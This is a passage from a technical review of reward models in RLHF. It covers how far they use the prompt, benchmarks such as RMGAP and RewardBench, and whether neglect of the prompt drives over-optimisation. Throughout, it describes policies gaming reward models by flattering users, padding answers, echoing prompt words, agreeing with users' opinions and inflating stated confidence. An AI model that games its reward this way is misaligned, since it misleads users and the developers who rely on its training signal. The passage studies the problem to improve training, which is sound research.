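These comparisons are across prompts, so they include differences in prompt offset. With random substitutes, those differences should largely cancel in the average, because a prompt with a high offset is as likely to be a substitute as an original. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski checked this by giving every prompt the same polite stock reply. The original prompt then scored above all four random substitutes 19% to 21% of the time, about what chance would give, compared with 88% to 99% for the real responses. The large drops therefore come from the mismatch between the substitute prompt and the response.

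Using a near prompt instead of a random one made little difference. The drop shrank by 2% to 13% for five of the models and grew slightly for Tulu 3. The models may distinguish similar prompts well, or the near prompts may not have been very similar. HelpSteer2 prompts are varied, and the closest of about 500 may still ask for something quite different. Shen and colleagues drew both prompts in a pair from a single kind of task, such as translation, so their pairs were probably harder to tell apart.

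Nearness does seem to matter once the prompts are close enough. With related prompts, the drop was 29% to 48% smaller than with random ones for every model but Tulu 3. Part of the remaining drop may arise because Qwen3-8B wrote all the related prompts and people wrote most of the originals, and a reward model might score any reply higher under a human-written prompt. With the stock reply, four of the six models were at chance. But DPA and the Llama-based Skywork model scored that reply higher under the original prompt than under all three related ones 43% and 47% of the time, against 25% by guessing, so those two were partly reacting to the prompts themselves.

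### Asking for part of the answer, or for more

In a further test on 170 to 199 single-turn prompts, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored responses under prompts that asked for only part of what the original did, and under prompts that asked for more. Scores now fell by 0.67 to 1.29 standard deviations for all six models. Random prompts lowered the same responses' scores by 3.3 to 3.9 standard deviations for every model except Tulu 3.

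The response scored highest under its own prompt 90% to 95% of the time when the substitute prompt asked for more, but only 69% to 79% of the time when it asked for less. Some of the apparent failures in the second case are reasonable, because a response that covers a whole question also covers any part of it. A user who asked only for the part would get an answer that was longer than necessary but not wrong.

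Paraphrases moved the scores much less than any of these changes of meaning, by 0.12 to 0.23 standard deviations on average. A second language model judged that 90% of the paraphrases kept the task the same, so a little of the movement may be a correct response to an altered request. Earlier turns in a conversation also affected the scores. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski kept only the user's last message in 163 longer conversations, the score of the final response moved by 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations across 17 models.

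On average, scores change more when the prompt's meaning changes more, as they should if scores are meant to track meaning. But many individual scores can still fail to follow this pattern. Scores can also move in the right direction without correcting the ranking, as the invented colour table showed.

### What happens to rankings without the prompt

Another test replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction, such as "Please respond." Modrzejewski and Radzikowski applied it to the HelpSteer responses. With the real prompts, a model's average score for a prompt correlated with the average human rating at 0.40 to 0.58. With the fixed instruction, the correlation fell to between −0.03 and 0.15.

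That result concerns averages across prompts, but the experiment also compared responses within a prompt, where offsets can't interfere. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated how steeply scores rise with human ratings among the responses to one prompt, measuring both in standard deviations. If a reward model ignored the prompt, replacing it with the fixed instruction wouldn't change this slope. The slope was between 0.34 and 0.54 with the real prompt and between −0.19 and 0.21 with the fixed instruction, where it was negative for three of the six models.

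A negative slope means that the model tended to score the less helpful response higher. One possible reason is that a helpful response is specific to its prompt, so it fits a bare "Please respond" less well than a vague reply does. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also acknowledge that some of the loss may occur because the fixed instruction is an unusual input.

The loss was smaller on HelpSteer2, where the slope fell from 0.40 to 0.22 for Skywork V2 and only from 0.30 to 0.23 for Tulu 3. About three quarters of Tulu 3's ability to distinguish quality on that dataset therefore came from the response alone. How much a reward model seems to need the prompt depends partly on the responses being compared. This also helps explain why these results differ from the mathematical ones, because a worked solution reveals most of its question, while many ordinary responses do not.

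Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also fitted the scores with separate terms for the response, the prompt and the match between them. The match term was the largest, at 4 to 18 times the size of the response term. In the colour table, the response-only part was larger than the matching part, but their relative sizes depend on which prompts are included. Nearly every response is a very poor answer to an unrelated prompt, so the matching part will look large when most of the prompts are unrelated. It can be small when the prompts look alike.

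Formatting greatly affects how much a reward model's scores depend on the prompt. The software that prepares a conversation for a language model adds a marker at the end of the response, and a scalar model usually reads its score there. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski left the marker out, the drop under random prompts shrank from 3.16 to 0.51 standard deviations for Skywork V2 and from 3.25 to 0.28 for URM. A developer who made this mistake would have a reward model that hardly distinguished relevant responses from irrelevant ones, even though the trained network could do so.

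### The same four responses under different prompts

The most direct recent test of rankings is *RMGAP*, a benchmark of 1,097 items from chat, writing, reasoning and safety. For each item, language models wrote four responses to the same request, deliberately varying the formality, length, technicality, objectivity and how tightly the text is organised. A language model then read all four responses and wrote a separate prompt for each, describing a situation in which that response would be the best choice. In one item, the request is to define armed robbery. One prompt comes from someone preparing legal documents who needs a precise definition, and another from someone who has to explain the crime to teenagers at a community workshop.

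Each response is the intended winner for exactly one of the four prompts. A reward model that ignores the prompt ranks the responses the same way every time, so its top choice is right for one prompt in four. On pairs, each intended winner is compared with the other three responses. The model's top-ranked response wins three of these comparisons, the second wins two, the third wins one and the fourth wins none, which makes 6 out of 12. A model that scores only general quality therefore can't exceed 25% on best-of-four or 50% on pairs. Contrast Instructions has the same safeguard, with two responses instead of four.

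*RMGAP* also includes two paraphrases of every prompt and measures how often all three phrasings produce exactly the same ranking of the four responses. The table shows six of the 24 set-ups, with two hypothetical models for comparison. All figures are percentages.

| Model | How it judges | Pairs | Best of four | Same ranking under all phrasings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (8B) | Scalar score | 70.0 | 49.2 | 58.0 |
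| Qwen3 (235B) | Ranks all four | 69.8 | 49.3 | 16.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ranks all four | 67.8 | 46.8 | 10.1 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | Probability of answering "yes, good" | 66.8 | 43.8 | 34.6 |
| Qwen3 (235B) | Rates each from 1 to 10 | 58.1 | 34.6 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Rates each from 1 to 10 | 52.5 | 29.2 | 42.3 |
| *Ignores the prompt* | – | 50 | 25 | 100 |
| *Ranks at random* | – | 50 | 25 | 0.2 |

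The best results were 69.97% on pairs, from Skywork V2, and 49.27% on best-of-four, from the much larger Qwen3 model. Both are well above chance, so these models do use the prompt when choosing between responses. Even so, the best model chose the wrong response about half the time when there were four options. The mistakes cluster to some extent, since the intended response would come first only 34% of the time if each of its three comparisons had an independent 70% chance of being correct.

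Skywork V2 did best on chat and safety items, where it ranked about 73% of pairs correctly, and worst on reasoning items, at 66%. Proofs and code probably leave less room for style, as *RMGAP* suggests, so the four responses to a reasoning item differ less.

Seven of the eight scalar models gave the same ranking under all three phrasings for 49% to 60% of the prompts, and the two implicit reward models did so for 56% to 59%. The fourteen generative set-ups ranged from 0.2% to 60%. The measure is strict because a swap between third and fourth place counts as a failure, even though a prompt settles only which response should come first. The low figures for judges that rank all four responses may also partly reflect changes in the order of the responses, because the test shuffled them before showing them to the judge.

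The eighth scalar model gave the same ranking only 0.6% of the time. It is presumably RM-Mistral-7B, which scored near chance, with 50.01% on pairs and 25.15% on best-of-four. A fault in the set-up seems a more likely explanation for these scores than the model ignoring the prompt, because a model that ignored the prompt would never change its ranking, and this one almost always did.

In *RMGAP*, all four responses are meant to be correct, so a reward model that picks the wrong one has misjudged what kind of explanation the user wanted, rather than, say, confused RAM with ROM. Language models wrote every prompt and response and did most of the checking, while people inspected a random 20% of the data. Nobody measured how often people would choose the intended response, so the highest attainable score is unknown. It may be well below 100%, because some of the intended winners are loosely structured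 or fragmented, and a reasonable reader might prefer a better organised response even when the prompt was written for the loose one.

### Details that decide which response obeys

RewardBench includes all 134 items of LLMBar's Neighbor subset, in which the wrong output answers a similar prompt. They belong to Chat Hard, a section of 456 items, so a score on Chat Hard gives some indication of how a model would do on them. RewardBench 2, a successor from Malik and colleagues, adds two more relevant tests. In Focus, the right response is the one that stays on topic. In Precise IF (for "instruction following"), it is the one that obeys an exact instruction, such as a ban on a certain letter. Both offer four responses to each prompt, so guessing gives 25%. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran their six models on all three, with these percentage accuracies:

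| Reward model | Chat Hard | Focus | Precise IF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | 84 | 96 | 49 |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1) | 89 | 94 | 41 |
| Tulu 3 | 56 | 51 | 36 |
| ArmoRM | 67 | 73 | 42 |
| URM | 85 | 97 | 46 |
| DPA | 68 | 75 | 30 |

The Llama-based Skywork model got 89% of Chat Hard right. Even if all its errors were on Neighbor items, it would still have scored just over 60% on them, close to the 64.2% GPT-4 scored without added rules. Its actual score on those items is probably much higher. The Chat Hard scores of Tulu 3, ArmoRM and DPA are too low to establish a similar minimum, so all three could be doing badly on Neighbor items.

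In the last two columns, three of the models nearly always recognised the on-topic response, but none of the six picked the response that obeyed an exact instruction even half the time. Sensitivity to unrelated prompts didn't predict success on Precise IF either. When the prompt was random, DPA's scores fell by 3.37 standard deviations and Skywork V2's by 3.16, yet DPA got 30% on Precise IF, barely better than guessing, while Skywork V2 got 49%.

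A reward model may score low on Precise IF even if it took the instruction into account, for example because it failed to detect a banned letter in a long response. The colour prompts avoid this problem, because the word "subtractive" and knowledge of the subject are enough to identify the right answer. So Precise IF probably understates how well these models would do on such pairs. But when the scores are used to train a policy, they reward responses that violate the instruction, whatever the cause.

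### Scalar models and judges

There is little evidence so far that generative judges, which can comment on the prompt in words, use it better than scalar models do. On *RMGAP*, the scalar Skywork V2 matched a Qwen3 judge with nearly thirty times as many parameters and was far more stable under paraphrase. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tested three open language models as judges on HelpSteer. The judges scored a response higher under its own prompt than under any of four random prompts 86% to 96% of the time. In the same test, the scalar model Tulu 3 did so 88% of the time, and the other scalar models did so 97% to 99% of the time.

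A judge model's measured accuracy depends heavily on how its verdict is extracted. *RMGAP* reports results for four methods using the same seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Scoring each response by the probability that the model would answer "yes" when asked whether it is good ranked 66.8% of pairs correctly. Scoring by the probability that the model would write the response itself gave 61.3%, asking it to rank all four responses gave 58.2%, and asking for a rating from 1 to 10 gave 43.8%. The last figure is below chance because whole-number ratings often tie, and a tie counts as an error. The model may well have detected differences between the prompts that its ratings were too coarse to show.

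Averaging several ratings doesn't eliminate ties. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had two recent closed models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, rate each HelpSteer response ten times on a short scale and took the mean. Sonnet still gave equal scores to 36% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt, and Haiku to 27%. When their scores differed, the models agreed with the human ratings about 75% of the time.

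Training appears to matter more than the form of the output. Llama 3.1 8B got 50.1% of the *RMGAP* pairs right when asked to rank the responses, which is no better than chance. A scalar Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 8B got 68.0%. Implicit reward models gained much less from their training. The Tulu 3 policy trained with DPO got 55.4% when used as a reward model, while the scalar Tulu 3 reward model with the same backbone got 62.7%.

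Neither *RMGAP* nor Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested a judge trained specifically to reason in writing, such as the Reward Reasoning Model. Such a judge would probably help most with exact instructions, because it can list the prompt's requirements and check each one. Zeng and colleagues improved GPT-4's judging by adding a few general rules, which supports this expectation, but the evidence is old and GPT-4 had no such training.

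### What has improved since 2023

Reward models have improved most clearly at recognising which prompt a response belongs to. Shen and colleagues' models scored a response higher under its own prompt than under a similar one about half the time. The six newer models scored a response higher under its own prompt than under any of the four nearest prompts 88% to 98% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. The near prompts in the newer test were probably easier to tell apart, so comparing the two results doesn't give the exact gain. Running the newer models on Contrast Instructions would measure it.

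Better base models may account for part of the gain. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 6,667 preference pairs from HelpSteer2, using the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. Both responses in each pair answered the same prompt, so the training data contained no deliberately mismatched prompts and responses. The model still scored a response higher with its own prompt than with any of four random prompts 95% of the time, and a 0.6-billion-parameter version did so 91% of the time. The networks had presumably learned to recognise relevant responses before preference training. Training on the human ratings of the same responses raised the larger model's average score drop under random prompts from 2.00 to 2.75 standard deviations, so the training target also matters.

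This weakens one explanation for the 2023 models' poor results, that training on pairs of responses to the same prompt can't teach a network to reward relevance. But random prompts are a much easier test than those Shen and colleagues used, and a 2023 model might have passed it too.

The newer models seem to do better when a change of prompt makes more of the response wrong. If the topic changes, nearly every sentence becomes irrelevant, and most of the models detect the change. If only the audience or purpose changes, every sentence is still true but the tone and level are off, and the best models pick the better of two responses about 70% of the time. If the prompt bans a letter, a single word can make the response wrong, and the models mostly fail. The colour prompts lie between the last two cases, because the wrong answer is on topic, well written and wrong only in the three colours it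 names. A policy is most likely to make mistakes of this sort, and the recent tests measure them least well, because none of the tests changes one decisive word in a prompt and has people confirm that the better response changes too.

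## Whether neglect of the prompt leads to over-optimisation

Shen and colleagues use the word "over-optimization" for two different problems. They attribute reward models' inconsistency to over-optimisation towards the training distribution. Most researchers would call this overfitting, meaning that the network has learned accidental features of its preference pairs that cause errors elsewhere. They also write that the KL penalty in reinforcement learning is there to reduce over-optimisation of the reward model. This is the usual meaning of the word, and it describes what happens to the policy.

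An overfitted reward model does no harm until someone optimises a policy against it, and even a reward model that does well on new preference pairs can mislead a policy if the optimisation goes far enough. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) call a reward model's reliance on misleading features "reward misgeneralization", and treat the question of how tightly to restrain the policy as a separate problem with its own remedies. Neglect of the prompt is a fault in the reward model, and it contributes to over-optimisation only if it makes true quality peak earlier, or fall further, when a policy trains on the scores.

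### Measuring over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI measured over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, published in October 2022. Tracking true quality through whole training runs would have taken too many human judgements, so they replaced people with a "gold" reward model, a six-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and recorded the gold model's scores for its responses. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers usually choose a gold model much larger than the proxy to imitate how human preferences are too complex for a finite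 network to capture.

They measured the amount of optimisation by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. Two curves fitted the gain in gold score, one for best-of-*n* and one for reinforcement learning (RL):

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The constant α determines the gain, and β determines how strongly further optimisation reduces it. Both take different values for the two methods. For best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β with a height of α²/4β, then returns to its starting value at *d* = α/β. A proxy with the same α and half the β therefore has a peak twice as high at twice the distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at *d* = exp(α/β − 1).

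The KL divergence of best-of-*n* is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is about 1.8 for 16 samples and 5.9 for 1,000. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-*n* formula from experiments with up to 1,000 samples. It also held in tests with up to 60,000, so it predicted results that had not been used to choose it.

Larger proxies reached higher gold scores. With the policy and the amount of data fixed, both constants for best-of-*n* changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size, and for reinforcement learning only β had to change. More training pairs also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 pairs learned very little. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* for a similar rise in score,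 so *d* is useful for comparing proxies under one method but not for comparing the methods.

These curves show how a proxy's errors grow relative to a gold model, but the gold model may have errors too. The gold model was a reward model from 2022, and the reward models of similar size that Shen and colleagues tested a year later barely used the prompt on look-alike pairs. If the gold model also neglected the prompt, a policy that exploited this neglect would have appeared to improve. The experiments therefore can't show how much neglect of the prompt contributed to the decline.

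### What later experiments add

The curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured true quality with GPT-4's comparisons and found that this curve had half the error of a quadratic one. A developer therefore can't avoid over-optimisation just by not using a separate reward model.

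Gao and colleagues found no equally clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues have since proposed one. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on *M* comparisons, with *M* ranging from 600 to 300,000. They then recorded the highest gold score that best-of-*n* reached with up to 8,192 samples. When the labels had no noise, this peak score rose in line with √(log *M*), with an *R*² of 0.97 to 0.99. A fit to log *M* was nearly as good, so the exact form is less certain than the general finding that more data brings slowly diminishing returns.

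Their theory gives a reason. Let σ be the spread of true rewards, *K* the KL budget, and *p* the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The gain Δ in true reward then satisfies

$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Increasing the KL budget *K* can raise this limit only until *K* reaches the logarithmic term, and beyond that a developer risks over-optimisation. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises that threshold by only about 2.3. Aouad and colleagues' experiments only selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy, and they leave human preferences and policy training for future work.

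The theory can't settle whether neglect of the prompt matters, because its assumptions rule the problem out. Each response has the same true reward under every prompt, and the prompt only determines which responses are candidates. The policy always picks from the candidates, so it could answer "red, green and blue" to the subtractive question only if that answer were a candidate.

### One shared habit or many separate mistakes

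There is still a good argument that neglect of the prompt should make over-optimisation worse. Write a score as

$$r(x,y)=q(x,y)+c(x)+u(y)+v(x,y),$$

where *q* is true quality, *c* is the prompt offset, *u* is the error in the response-only part and *v* is the error in the matching part. The offset doesn't affect which response wins. If *u* is higher for responses that open with flattery, the policy gains by flattering every user, whatever the prompt. An error in *v* may help only once. Extra credit for "red, green and blue" under the subtractive prompt is no use to a policy answering a question about RAM.

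Reinforcement learning adjusts one set of parameters for all prompts. Updates that favour flattery push them in much the same direction whatever the prompt, so they accumulate, whereas updates that favour unrelated mistakes mostly don't reinforce one another. A reward model that neglects the prompt has to predict people's preferences from the response alone, so more of its error should lie in *u*, the part that doesn't depend on the prompt. On this argument, a policy will learn to exploit such a model's errors sooner.

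An example with invented numbers shows which part of the argument depends on training. Suppose that 50% of a policy's responses are poor, 48% are good, and 2% have a flaw that the reward model scores highly. Poor responses have a true quality and a score of 0, good ones have 1 for both, and flawed ones have a true quality of 0 but a score of 2. Best-of-*n* returns a flawed response whenever the sample contains one.

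| Samples (*n*) | Average score | Average true quality | Flawed responses chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 2% |
| 4 | 1.02 | 0.86 | 8% |
| 16 | 1.28 | 0.72 | 28% |
| 64 | 1.73 | 0.27 | 73% |

The score keeps rising while true quality rises and then falls, as in the experiments. The flaw behind the table's figures could be a flattering opening under every prompt or a different misreading of each one, such as giving the additive colours for the subtractive question and the expansion of ROM for the question about RAM. The figures are the same either way because best-of-*n* treats each prompt separately.

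The two kinds of flaw have different effects once a developer fine-tunes the policy on the responses chosen from 64 samples. If the flaw is flattery, 73% of the training responses open with it, and the policy can learn to open its responses to new prompts the same way. The chance that a single response to a new prompt is flawed might then rise from 2% to 73%. If the flaws are unrelated misreadings, 73% of the training responses are still wrong, but learning to misname the subtractive colours doesn't teach the policy to misread other prompts, so its error rate on new prompts could stay near 2%.

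The simplest statistical account of over-optimisation agrees that sharing doesn't matter to selection alone. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy score equal to the true score *X* plus independent noise *Z*, both normally distributed. The expected fraction of any gain in proxy score that is real is then

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)},$$

which depends on how large the noise is but not on whether different prompts share it. Under these assumptions the gold score would never fall, so the decline in their experiments must involve errors of some other kind, as the rare but highly scored flaw does in the table.

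The argument can fail even for a policy in training, because the parts of a score add together. A reward model could score the right answer to the subtractive question ten points above a wrong one and still add half a point for flattery. The policy would then learn to answer "Great question! Cyan, magenta and yellow". Making the reward model more sensitive to the prompt prevents only habits that conflict with a correct answer, and the policy will still tend to learn other habits that the reward model favours.

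A policy can exploit some prompt-dependent errors in a reward model by learning a single habit. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) includes overlap with the prompt in its list of biases, measured as the fraction of a response's tokens that also appear in the prompt. The overlapping words differ from prompt to prompt, but a policy can learn to repeat whatever the user wrote. It can likewise learn to agree with whatever opinion the user expresses. Both errors belong to the matching part, and a reward model can make them only if it uses the prompt.

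### A policy trained on a more consistent reward model

In the most direct test so far, Shen and colleagues trained two policies from LLaMA-7B on StackExchange questions, one with an ordinary reward model and the other with a reward model fine-tuned on contrast-format examples from the same site. Human raters judged the policies' answers to 500 test questions, scoring each criterion 0% for no, 50% for partly or unsure, and 100% for yes. GPT-4 also graded both policies from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of difficult reasoning and instruction-following tasks.

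| Measure | Ordinary reward model | Contrast-trained reward model |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, one turn | 3.44 | 3.89 |
| MT-Bench, several turns | 2.39 | 3.18 |
| Usefulness | 50.9% | 57.8% |
| Relevance | 92.4% | 92.2% |
| Factuality | 49.1% | 50.0% |

The gain in usefulness was statistically significant, but the relevance figures fit poorly with a simple version of the argument. The ordinary reward model had done no better than chance on look-alike StackExchange prompts, yet the policy trained on its scores stayed on topic in nearly all its answers, probably because of the KL penalty and the policy's earlier fine-tuning. However, raters were judging whether the answer was about the right topic, and a reward model could neglect a decisive word such as "subtractive" without causing the policy to go off topic.

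One printed example is a question about whether "lemonade" is countable. The policy trained on the ordinary scores replied that the word can't be used countably for a single glass, but then recommended ordering "a lemonade" with a meal. The other policy said that the word is usually uncountable but can mean a glass of lemonade. Shen and colleagues observe that answers from the ordinary policy tended to become less useful as they went on. That would fit a reward for length, but the ratings don't establish that there was one.

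The experiment doesn't show that better use of the prompt caused the improvement. The contrast-trained reward model learned from different examples, which may have improved it in other ways. The experiment also compared only one pair of reward models. The significance test accounts for chance in the choice of questions, but a second pair of training runs could have given a different result.

Shen and colleagues' comparison also does not show that the ordinary policy was over-optimised, because they compared finished policies and did not measure quality at successive values of KL divergence. The ordinary policy may have improved and then declined, or it may have improved steadily towards a worse target. We would expect a less accurate reward model to produce a worse policy in either case.

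### Length and related habits

Researchers have studied length bias most. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers ask annotators to prefer informative responses, which tend to be longer, so a reward model can learn to favour length itself. Formatting and flattery can affect scores in a similar way. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* also examines paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold text. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a case in which a reward model inadvertently learned to score apologies highly and over-optimisation followed.

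A preference for length is also the most plausible link between neglect of the prompt and over-optimisation. Someone who asks what RAM stands for needs a few words, while someone who asks how it works may need several paragraphs. A reward model that neglects the prompt can learn only an average rule instead of a separate standard for each question. If longer responses usually won in the training pairs, that rule will favour padding even when the prompt calls for a short answer.

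*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that a model's reward rose while its accuracy fell during reinforcement learning on legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50.0% to 33.3%. On a larger set of 320, the trained model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers were 86 words longer on average and had more citations and legal jargon. A policy can make these changes to an answer about any case, as the shared-habit argument predicts, but the figures don't show which of them raised the reward.

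Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that subtracting the effect of one feature, such as length, from the score can lead the policy to exploit another, such as confidence or flattery. This can happen because these features are correlated with one another and partly informative about quality.

They trained Llama 3.2 3B on an eight-billion-parameter Skywork V2 reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward in proportion to the number of tokens, with four runs at each of three penalty strengths. The average response was 204 tokens with no penalty and 170 with the strongest. The policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Stated confidence also became a poorer guide to whether an answer was right. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, and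 flattery didn't change measurably.

Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the decline. It is less clear whether it did so by redirecting optimisation pressure. A policy that has to be brief may drop its hedges and its working to save tokens, even if the reward model gives no credit for confidence. Training a policy on the length penalty alone could test this. Lamparth and colleagues note that penalising length discourages hedging.

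Their test of an earlier length correction is more closely related to the prompt. Across five reward models, the correction cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled responses to different AlpacaEval prompts. But within single prompts, the four strongest models tended to score shorter responses higher after the correction, and for three of them the correlation moved further from zero. On GSM8K maths problems, all five still scored longer solutions higher. A correction that looks right on average can therefore be too strong for some prompts and too weak for others, which matters because a policy learns from comparisons within each prompt.

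Lamparth and colleagues distinguish this problem from over-optimisation of a fixed reward model, because it comes from changing the reward and can appear under moderate optimisation. It still matters for attempts to cure over-optimisation by making reward models use the prompt. Such training might reduce the reward for padding but increase the reward for repeating the prompt's words. The reward model would then score better on tests such as Contrast Instructions but give the policy a new weakness to exploit.

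Length corrections have had mixed results in direct training too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that a length correction changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but did not reduce over-optimisation, and might have made it worse. It also found that smaller models, and models with smaller KL budgets, relied more on simple features such as length. This could help explain why larger proxies are less prone to over-optimisation.

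### Reward models that already use the prompt

Good use of the prompt doesn't remove the limits on optimisation. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small Qwen3 networks that could usually tell a response's own prompt from random ones. The proxies of Aouad and colleagues also came from the Qwen3 family and presumably had a similar ability, yet the gold score they could reach still depended on how many comparisons they had learned from. But they may have neglected finer details, such as one decisive word.

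Accuracy on preference benchmarks is also a poor guide to the policy that a reward model will produce. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B, each with a different proportion of the training labels reversed. They treated each in turn as the gold model and the other nine as proxies. Across the 90 pairings, a proxy's accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with how well best-of-*n* sampling scored on the gold model, and 0.61 with how well a policy scored after reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. Proxies with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

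Optimisation changes the responses the reward model has to compare. As *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out, benchmarks contain fixed responses, but in reinforcement learning the reward model must correctly rank the current policy's own responses to its training prompts. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, simply drawing test responses from the policy didn't consistently improve prediction. The most informative pairs for reinforcement learning were those in which the preferred response ranked near the top. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) likewise argues that comparing average proxy and gold scores misses differences among high-scoring responses, which affect the policy most.

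Wen and colleagues also had GPT-4o reword some of the test prompts without changing their meaning. The more prompts were reworded, the less well test accuracy predicted the results of reinforcement learning, although its prediction of best-of-*n* results was less affected. A test whose prompts are worded differently from those in training may therefore miss errors that the policy will encounter there.

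More recent work confirms, with qualifications, that reward model benchmarks only weakly predict policy performance. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that its scores tracked best-of-*n* performance but hardly distinguished between policies trained by reinforcement learning. Reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality. Performance dropped significantly when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, or when the reward model was trained on a different range of prompts. For generative reward models, *R-Align* (2026) found that the accuracy of their verdicts predicted policy performance only weakly. A measure that also checked the written reasons predicted it much better, with a correlation of 0.947 on the HelpSteer3 dataset.

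*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites evidence that a reward model's worst results are more informative than its average. Look-alike prompts may be too rare in a general benchmark to affect the average much, so neglect of the prompt could still be harmful even though ordinary accuracy is a weak predictor. Contrast training barely changed ordinary accuracy, so response consistency could be part of what the benchmarks miss. To find out, researchers would have to measure response consistency in a range of reward models and compare it with the policies those models produce.

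Contrast Instructions is a fixed test set, so a high score on it can't guarantee that a particular policy will improve, even if scores and improvement are strongly correlated. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a correction to a reward model can succeed with one starting policy and fail with another, although every score on a fixed test set is the same in both cases. The proof holds even if the test can use the true reward.

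### An experiment that would isolate the effect

Researchers could test the shared-habit argument on its own by adding artificial errors to a gold model's scores. In one version, formal responses would get the same bonus under every prompt. In another, a coin toss for each prompt would decide whether formal or informal responses got a bonus of that size. Only the first version would reward a single habit. Researchers would also need a version that always favoured informal responses, because formality may itself affect quality.

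If the argument is right, best-of-*n* should lose about as much true quality with the coin-toss bonus as with the average of the two uniform ones. Reinforcement learning should lose more with the uniform bonuses, especially on prompts outside the training set.

A second experiment would be needed to show that real reward models behave this way. Researchers would train two groups of proxies from the same base network on equal numbers of preference pairs, with several runs in each group. One group's training data would include some look-alike prompts whose rankings reverse, and the other's would have ordinary pairs in their place. The same gold model would label all the pairs, after people had checked that it ranks responses to look-alike prompts correctly. Researchers should then compare proxies that have similar ordinary accuracy but different response consistency.

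Researchers would then train policies against both groups of proxies without a KL penalty and record the proxy and gold scores at many values of *d*. They would also rescore early and late responses under unrelated prompts. Any rise in the proxy score that remained under those prompts would come from the response-only part. If neglect of the prompt contributes to over-optimisation, the gold score should peak earlier or lower with the less consistent proxies, and more of the rise in those proxies' scores should remain under unrelated prompts. If both groups' gold scores peaked at the same *d* and then fell equally fast, neglect of the prompt might still make a policy worse, but it would not be driving over-optimisation.

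## Training reward models to take account of the prompt

Methods for making reward models use the prompt differ in how they treat the part of a score that depends only on the response. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, regard it as a shortcut that training should remove. They call response features unrelated to the prompt "artifacts", such as length, bold type and stock openings.

But a feature can be independent of the prompt without being spurious. Clear writing depends only on the response and is part of its real quality, and instructions for making a weapon are dangerous whatever the user asked. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) instead distinguish attributes that determine quality from attributes that merely accompany it in the training data. They count factuality among the attributes that determine quality, even though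 a false claim usually stays false under another prompt.

How much the two positions conflict depends on which prompts are included in the average. Suppose a clear and a garbled explanation of subtractive colours score 2 and 0 under prompt A, which they answer, and both score −3 under 99 unrelated prompts. The clear one's average over all 100 prompts is only 0.02 higher, so the response-only parts are nearly equal, even though it scores 2 points higher under prompt A. A reward model can therefore give full credit for clear writing in relevant responses and almost none in irrelevant ones. Harmful text is a harder case, because a developer would probably want a low score for weapon instructions even when the question was about ink.

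### Rewording responses, and adding look-alike prompts

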